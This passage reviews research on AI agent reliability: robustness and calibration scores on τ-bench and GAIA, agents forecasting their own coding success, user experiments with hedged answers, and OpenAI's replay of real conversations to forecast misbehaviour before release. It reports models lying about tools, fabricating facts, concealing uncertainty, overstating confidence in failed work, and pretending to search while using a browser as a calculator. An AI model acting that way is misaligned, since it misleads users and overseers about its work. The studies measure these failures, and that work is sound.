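For each changed condition, the robustness score is the agent's accuracy under that condition divided by its original accuracy. The 15 agents averaged 0.97 with tool faults, 0.95 with changed formats and 0.86 with paraphrases, so they lost about 14% of their original accuracy when the instructions were reworded. The score compares average accuracy, so extra attempts do not exaggerate the loss the way they did in CatAttack's combined figure. But the score is capped at 1, so random variation will pull an agent's average score below 1 even if rewording has no effect on it.

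Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with superficial rewording. The two tests were not equally severe, however. The software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a fault reaches the agent is

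$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about 2% per call. An agent that makes ten calls would meet a fault in only 19% of its runs, whereas every run in the paraphrase test has a reworded instruction. The high score for faults may mostly reflect how rare they were.

Some paraphrases may also have changed the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. A paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them, and asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. The paper describes a filter for stray formatting and very short paraphrases but no check that the meaning stayed the same.

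The effect of rewording also depended on the kind of task. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy with the paraphrases, while GPT-5.2 lost 13%. On GAIA, accuracy dropped markedly for several models. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request leads to a narrow set of actions however the customer words it. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can start the wrong web search and build every later step on it. A developer who tested rewording only on customer service tasks could therefore miss a weakness that matters for research tasks.

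The paper reports how rewording affects accuracy but not how it affects confidence. An agent that fails a reworded task with low reported confidence is much less dangerous than one that fails with 90% reported confidence, and the published scores do not distinguish between them.

### Why calibration improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that recent models are noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks, and that Claude models are especially well calibrated. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

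The table compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 26 airline tasks, using Princeton's pages for each model. Higher scores are better on those pages, so the table's calibration errors and Brier scores are 1 minus the scores given there. Haiku's figures come from an earlier edition.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Accuracy plus error (%) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
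| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 42.3 | 47.1 | 89.4 | 0.468 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3 | 27.2 | 87.5 | 0.305 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5 | 11.0 | 90.5 | 0.156 | 0.72 |

The paper describes all agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident, so the fourth column should roughly equal mean confidence, as it would for the overconfident models on Humanity's Last Exam. So all three models were probably around 90% confident on average. The Brier scores support this, because if each model had stated the confidence in the fourth column after every attempt, the scores would have been 0.466, 0.313 and 0.175, close to the actual ones.

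Calibration therefore seems to improve between these models mostly because their accuracy rises, while the confidence they report changes little. An agent that always reports about 90% confidence will be badly calibrated again when its tasks get harder, like the earlier model that gave every answer 70% confidence.

This does not apply to every agent. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, so it must have reported much lower confidence on at least some tasks.

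The 0.15 rise in AUROC from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. With 78 attempts per model, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.07 even if all the attempts were independent, and repeated attempts at the same task are not. The printed formula also gives no credit for ties, which would lower the score of any agent that repeatedly reports the same confidence.

The paper's plots of accuracy against the share of tasks kept are also less encouraging. On τ-bench, dropping low-confidence attempts helped most agents no more than dropping attempts at random, and the paper lists only Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. Discrimination on τ-bench may have improved, but it started near chance. On GAIA, most agents' confidence was somewhat useful.

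High accuracy did not guarantee good discrimination either. In Princeton's combined table, the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, has an AUROC of 0.54, the same as an agent with 27.9% accuracy. The agent with the best AUROC, 0.75, has an accuracy of 74.6%.

### Faulty tasks and measured overconfidence

The 24 airline tasks that the team removed were faulty in different ways. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Other tasks were ambiguous or referred to dates that had already passed. An agent that handles such a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident because its answer doesn't match the key.

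An earlier edition of the dashboard shows the size of this effect for 13 agents. The table averages scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the checked tasks and from Princeton's page for the full set.

| Average over 13 agents | All 50 tasks | 26 checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 44.4 | 62.0 |
| Calibration error (%) | 45.7 | 31.7 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Removing the faulty tasks cut the average calibration error by 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by nearly 18. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence after each of 50 tasks. It completes 21 of the 26 sound tasks, but only 8 of its results on the 24 faulty ones match the answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks raises its accuracy from 58% to 81% and cuts its calibration error from 32 to 9 percentage points, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

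The repairs to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar but smaller effect. In both cases, a developer who trusted the original answer keys might have trained a model to be less confident about correct work. AUROC on τ-bench hardly changed, so faulty keys do not explain why agents were so bad at telling their successes from their failures.

The cleaned set could in turn make agents look better than they are. Real customers send ambiguous requests, and an agent that confidently guesses what they mean is showing overconfidence that matters in practice. Removing ambiguous tasks makes the marking fairer but leaves this failure untested.

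### Has reliability really lagged behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. It excludes safety because averaging would hide rare but severe violations. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

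In the final table, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, and the top agent has 74.6% and 0.87. The rise in reliability looks small partly because even weak agents score about 0.9 for robustness, and an agent can be consistent by failing every time. The top agent closes 70% of the gap between the lowest-ranked agent and a perfect score in accuracy, and 58% in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The results on GAIA are stronger evidence of a lag, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors there but no more reliable.

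Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in reliability between these two agents. It depends on accuracy more than the paper implies when it calls its metrics independent of raw accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.51 for predictability if it completes 40% of its tasks, and 0.83 if it completes 80%.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would make reliability metrics redundant only at perfect accuracy, when an agent would always succeed and could always report 100% confidence. Current models are far from that level on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can also fail very differently, one on a fixed group of tasks and the other at random.

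Their data support the reply. Three agents in the final table have accuracies between 49.9% and 52.8%, but their calibration errors are 26%, 31% and 39%, and their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.73. A company choosing among them would learn little from accuracy alone. Reliability is also harder to measure in better agents, because they fail less often. An agent with 95% accuracy would fail only six or seven times in 130 attempts, too few for a useful estimate of AUROC.

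Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of agent tasks, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold could give quite different results. The choice of metrics is subjective, and the safety scores rely on GPT-4o as the judge. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

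The paper argues that its metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release. This is a reasonable guess made in hindsight. The team did not test either product or compare any agent's scores with its later failures in use.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes using the metrics to approve agents for release. It calls them fairly standard and recommends setting a minimum for each one before testing begins. It keeps the scores separate, so near-perfect robustness to rare faults can't offset poor discrimination. But a minimum is only useful if it relates to failures at the bank or insurer that sets it, and neither benchmark includes financial advice or trading.

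### Predictions before, during and after a task

The Princeton researchers asked agents for their confidence only after the agents had finished. An earlier warning would save money and could prevent damage. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked for predictions at several points during 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that typically require changes to several files.

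The same model solved each task and, as a separate agent, predicted whether the solution would pass. Before work began, the predicting agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work it saw the steps taken so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a final version, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| When the agent predicts | GPT-5.2-Codex: mean prediction (%) | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: mean prediction (%) | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: mean prediction (%) | AUROC |
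|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70 | 0.62 | 99 | 0.53 | 64 | 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 0.53 | 87 | 0.49 | 58 | 0.62 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 0.53 | 67 | 0.64 | 17 | 0.52 |
| After finishing | 73 | 0.58 | 77 | 0.51 | 61 | 0.55 |
| After finishing and looking for bugs | 61 | 0.55 | 62 | 0.57 | 47 | 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35 | | 22 | | 27 | |

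All three models were far too confident before and after attempting the tasks. Seeing the finished patch did not help them tell good solutions from bad ones, and AUROC was slightly higher before they started. The differences in AUROC are too small to be significant with 100 tasks, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent predicted a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

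Confidence fell over the course of both successful and failed runs. Claude's fell further on tasks it went on to complete (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A system that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have abandoned a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

The falling confidence did lower calibration error. GPT's error was 19% three quarters of the way through the work and 42% after finishing. Kaddour and colleagues write that looking for bugs gave the best calibration of all their methods, but for GPT and Claude this is true only if we leave out the predictions made during the work. GPT's error was 30% after looking for bugs. Claude's was 24%, compared with 19% halfway through the work.

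Looking for bugs can reveal real problems. One patch that failed added a field to a search in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. An ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of success, while the agent that looked for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would drop the field from the results.

For GPT, however, the bug-finding prompt lowered predictions by about the same amount for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points). A formula that rescaled GPT's ordinary predictions reduced the calibration error to 1%, though this would be unsurprising if the researchers fitted and scored it on the same tasks. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered predictions more for bad patches, but the differences were not statistically significant. The prompt also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

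If each model had stated its own average success rate for every task, the Brier scores would have been 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' actual scores after looking for bugs were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. A developer with records of past tasks would therefore get more accurate probabilities from a model's overall success rate than from asking the model, but couldn't use that single rate to decide which patches to check.

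Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

SWE-bench Pro runs tests to decide whether a patch succeeds. Kaddour and colleagues do not report checking whether those tests reject correct patches, a fault like that of τ-bench's answer keys, which rejected correct bookings. Faulty tests could account for some of the measured overconfidence, but they could account for all of GPT's only if they rejected correct patches on 38 of the 100 tasks.

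Kaddour and colleagues suggest using predictions made beforehand to decide which tasks to give an agent, and the bug-finding review to decide which patches to accept. With an AUROC of 0.64, Claude's review would rank a bad patch above a good one about a third of the time, so people would still have to check the patches it approves.

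## What people do with a model's stated uncertainty

An accurate confidence score prevents an error only if a reader takes more care with the answers that are likely to be wrong. Since 2024, several research groups have run experiments to test whether readers do this.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

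In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the explanations that the models normally write:

| Model | Questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of that information reached the readers. The readers' figures may be slightly too low, because the paper's printed formula gives no credit for ties. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who did not, with a calibration error of about 29% in both groups.

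Longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answers without helping them spot errors. A second experiment compared long explanations, short explanations and bare answers, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Across the three models, readers believed long explanations most and bare answers least, but their AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. This is a particular problem for brittle reasoning, because a model that has used an irrelevant number can still write a full explanation of its calculation.

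### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second experiment also varied the wording by making the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of their real confidence. Readers believed the answers more as the wording became more certain, so they understood the phrases.

Steyvers and colleagues then used these ratings to simulate a model that chooses its words honestly. They set two cut-offs on the model's token-based confidence *p*:

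$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{not sure} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{somewhat sure} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{sure} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

In the ratings where the wording a reader had seen happened to fit this rule, readers' calibration and AUROC were both closer to the model's own than in the full set of ratings.

The participants in the experiment did not use a system that worked this way, however. They saw phrases chosen without regard to the model's confidence. If the phrases had reflected that confidence, participants might have learned to rely on them more. Instructing the model to sound unsure could also introduce errors into its explanation. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When it was told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

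The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does little to help someone who has no better one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

People who use a model can do slightly worse than the model alone, even when it helps them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people on questions where guessing would give 50%. They got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to a language model, but the model alone got 75%. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, but the difference was too small for them to match its accuracy. A developer who knew only the model's score would have overestimated how well people do with its help.

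### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge's effect on people's behaviour depends on its wording and on what accompanies it. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of the time with "I'm sure it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller effect when the hedge introduced a full answer with links to sources. (This is a different team from the one behind the mARC-QA test.) The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot replies and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. These answers were right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups,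 a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI reached the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time. Seeing the AI's unhedged answers raised agreement by 22.5 points, and the first-person hedges removed about a quarter of that increase.

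The group without AI was still the most accurate and the fastest. This is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and the group without it searched the web for 93% of its answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

Random hedges could improve accuracy only by making people more careful in general. A breakdown by Kim and colleagues shows this happening. It gives the share of right answers separately for questions the AI got right and wrong:

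| What participants saw | AI was right (%) | AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |

These percentages come from separate statistical models with large margins of error, so comparisons between groups are rough. But when the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group were about 11 points more accurate than people in the group without hedges, even on answers that had no hedge. Seeing some hedges seems to have made people warier of all the answers.

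General wariness helps when half the answers are wrong, but most people use systems that are right far more often. Within the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised accuracy by 8.4 points, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it by 3.0. If *w* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, a random hedge breaks even when

$$8.4\,w = 3.0\,(1-w)$$

which gives a *w* of about 26%. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives 43%. On a system with a lower error rate, hedges would have to be more common on wrong answers than on right ones to do any good.

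### Numbers in place of words

A percentage is more precise than "I'm not sure", and a developer can test its calibration directly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted the task used by Kim and colleagues to see whether numbers help. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with GPT-4o mini's replies, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and another saw a percentage for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw the less probable words highlighted in red.

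| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 65.7 |
| Percentage for the whole reply | 65.7 | 61.7 |
| Percentage for each step | 66.9 | 64.6 |
| Highlighted words | 73.0 | 64.8 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Showing a single percentage did not significantly change agreement either. However, with 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a drop of six points, which is how much first-person hedges reduced agreement. People who saw the percentage were slightly less confident in their own final answers.

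Highlighting words increased agreement, whereas a warning should reduce it. This is possibly because token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so most words in a false sentence can look safe.

The step-by-step percentages seem to have replaced outside checks. Participants who saw them searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those shown no uncertainty. The paper also reports that link clicks fell from 56% to 32%, but its separate rates for right and wrong replies, 12% and 20%, cannot average to 32%. The fall in searches is therefore better evidence. Displaying uncertainty may have made the reply look as though it had already been checked.

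The experiment is a weak test of accurate numbers, because the model itself stated the percentages for whole replies and steps, and the researchers did not select replies for good calibration. Asking for a number may also make overconfidence worse. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale.

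In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) corrected the probabilities produced by simple classifiers, not language models, before showing them to people. In one experiment, 150 people saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. The correction cut calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans, but it did not noticeably change participants' trust or how closely their decisions followed the forecasts.

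The original errors were small, so people had little to notice. A language model that states 90% confidence and is right 40% of the time would need a much larger correction, which people might react to.

Nizri and colleagues did strengthen the link by exaggerating the corrected numbers. Prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, holds that people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

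$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With the study's γ of 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore showed about 90% when the real probability was 80%. Decisions followed these numbers more closely, but people may not have decided better. Moving the numbers towards 0 and 100 spreads them out, which can raise their correlation with decisions even if people react to each number as before. A user who compared the displayed percentages with actual outcomes would also find them overconfident.

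### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, while Steyvers and colleagues simulated informative hedges. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly targeted hedges with hedges a model could produce itself.

In the puzzle, one partner sees the target pattern and describes the pieces needed, and an AI chooses among 24 similar-looking pieces. If the partner asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one. The 210 participants read recorded games with GPT-4.1 as the AI and decided whether to accept its latest move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

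| What participants saw | Accepted right moves (%) | Accepted wrong moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7 | 36.4 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8 | 30.1 |

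With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. People who saw hedges only on wrong moves were much better at telling right moves from wrong ones, and did about as well as those who could see the board. But to place those hedges, the researchers had to know which moves were wrong.

For the realistic version, they asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Compared with the description alone, these hedges cut acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 6.9. The model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50 on the moves in the study, so the hedges were little better than random. The result shows how much damage an uninformative signal can do. A better signal would presumably give results somewhere between those of the two versions.

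The result for the plain description may be the most useful one for developers. The description added about five words and cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, while barely reducing acceptance of right ones, because it gave people something to compare with their own instruction. It needed no estimate of uncertainty, so it could also expose an error the model was sure about. Similarly, in the rolls problem, a reply that states "I subtracted the seven poppy-seed rolls" lets the reader see the mistake. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, simply writing more only made readers more confident.

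### A warning on 30% of answers

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It puts a warning on 300 answers, and these include half of the errors. The other 200 warnings are on right answers. (If we score the presence of a warning as low confidence, its AUROC is 0.625, close to the best figures for the coding agents that predicted their own success.)

If readers check every warning and each check finds the right answer, 100 errors remain. If they check one warning in three, they find about 33 errors and 167 remain. One in three is a plausible rate, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked at least one link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers. Some also searched the web, but the participants were not interrupting their ordinary work to check.

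People also make mistakes when they check a model's answers. Without AI, participants in that experiment were right on 64.7% of the questions the AI got wrong and 77.9% of those it got right. If readers checked all 300 warnings by ignoring the model and answering the questions themselves, and did equally well, they would correct 65 errors but replace 44 right answers with wrong ones.

| | Check every warning | Check one in three |
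|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 300 | 100 |
| Errors left if checks never fail | 100 | 167 |
| Errors left if checks fail as often as in the experiment | 180 | 193 |

The last row is pessimistic, because a reader would normally weigh the model's answer against the search results. But it shows that a developer who counts only the errors a warning catches will overestimate the benefit to users. In this example the warning catches half the errors, and the number that reach a final decision falls by between 3% and 50%, depending on what readers do.

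The 100 errors without a warning would remain in every case. Many of them would probably come from brittle reasoning, because sample agreement misses errors that a model repeats. Readers may also take the lack of a warning to mean that the answer is sound. One participant told Kim and colleagues, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

### The cost of too many warnings

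The same warning rate is harder to justify when a model is more accurate. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, 300 warnings that catch half the errors include 275 false alarms. A reader has to check 12 warnings to find one error, compared with three in the original example. With the failure rates in the table's last row, checking all 300 flagged answers would raise the total number of errors from 50 to about 95. Developers should therefore have a model warn less often as it improves, even if it misses more of the remaining errors. Training that makes stated confidence more accurate could reduce this trade-off by moving warnings from right answers to wrong ones.

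Warnings also affect whether people want to use a system. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the search engine again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 without hedges. The wording that improved accuracy most was also the one that made people reluctant to return. Their reluctance was reasonable because the system was wrong half the time, but the same reaction to a system that is right 95% of the time could send them to a competitor that hedges less and makes more mistakes.

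Citing Kim and colleagues, Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, but it warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users. The error rate in such a test needs to be roughly the one users will encounter. In the experiments by Steyvers, Kim, Villavicencio, Poelitz and their colleagues, between about 37% and 64% of the answers or moves were wrong, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate product.

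## Forecasting failures before release: OpenAI's replay of real conversations

How often a model's answers should carry warnings depends on how often they will be wrong in use, which is hard to find out before release. OpenAI gives an unreleased model real conversations that people had with its predecessor and counts how often the new replies go wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation and test it on OpenAI's own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). OpenAI published a shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, on 16 June 2026.

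The study measures predictive validity directly, unlike the Princeton team's tests of agents, but its forecasts concern misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool or writing hateful text, rather than errors of reasoning.

### How the replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers randomly sample recent ChatGPT conversations from which software has already removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message, discarding GPT-5.2's reply and everything that followed, and have GPT-5.4 write a new reply.

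An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before. For each known kind, GPT-5 grades the replies using instructions from the researchers, and the share it flags is the forecast rate. The researchers fix the forecast and the instructions before the release. Afterwards, GPT-5 grades the new model's real replies in the same way, and the researchers compare the two rates.

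OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty. One of these, concealed uncertainty, means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Another, fabricated facts, means presenting something as true when the model's reasoning indicates it is false.

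### Predicting rises and falls

OpenAI already had a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. It uses them as adversarial probes in its release decisions. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so over three releases there were 27 changes to predict with each method.

| Size of the actual change | Number of changes | Replay predicted the direction | Challenging prompts predicted the direction |
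|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For the larger changes, the replay was right 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 13 cases. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 67% to 99% for the replay and from 29% to 77% for the challenging prompts. Evaluators seldom report such ranges. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

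The two intervals overlap, but both methods made predictions for the same 13 changes, so a paired comparison is fairer. The replay was right and the challenging prompts were wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Three of those five cases concern extremist content. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts on that subject, so the prompts could not predict any change. Without these three cases, the replay scores nine out of ten and the prompts score seven. The replay's success on extremism also depended on very few replies. Its rate was 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 0.7 for GPT-5, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000.

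The replay is probably better than the prompts at predicting large changes, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. For small changes, the replay did no better than the prompts.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how common each misbehaviour will be. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the replay would forecast the model's misbehaviour rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, but the results did not support it.

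They scored each forecast with the negative log-likelihood. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the rate observed after release, the penalty per reply is

$$L = -\bigl[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

Like the Brier score, this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was lower). These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

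| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best at predicting how often models lie about tools. The rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. A developer who had assumed no change would have missed a serious deterioration.

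The replay's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's old rate would also have been too low as a forecast, but only by a factor of three.

The forecasts were also poor for the two kinds of misbehaviour closest to uncertainty reporting. The old rate of concealed uncertainty was within about 1% of the new one, but the forecast was 37% too high. The replay predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose by a fifth.

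Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, over all three releases. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The largest error was a factor of 21 for the replay and about 5 for the old rates.

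The replay looks better among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it predicted eight more accurately than the old rates did. But assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor for every rate in this group, and nobody knows before release which rates will be in the group. A developer can only pick out the large changes that the replay forecasts. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them.

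### When the forecast was frozen

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the later forecasts.

| Version | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against challenging prompts |
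|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made both corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other made the forecasts from the challenging prompts more accurate. Williams and colleagues therefore advise against treating the final advantage over the challenging prompts as confirmed.

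Registering the forecasts before looking at the outcomes protects against choosing whichever version fits best. But a release decision can use only what is available at the time, and the March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative. The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three rows, because readers could not have seen this from the last row alone.

### Why the forecasts missed

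A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users have different conversations, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Write *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*(5.4 → 5.4) for its rate on its own. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{actual}}$$

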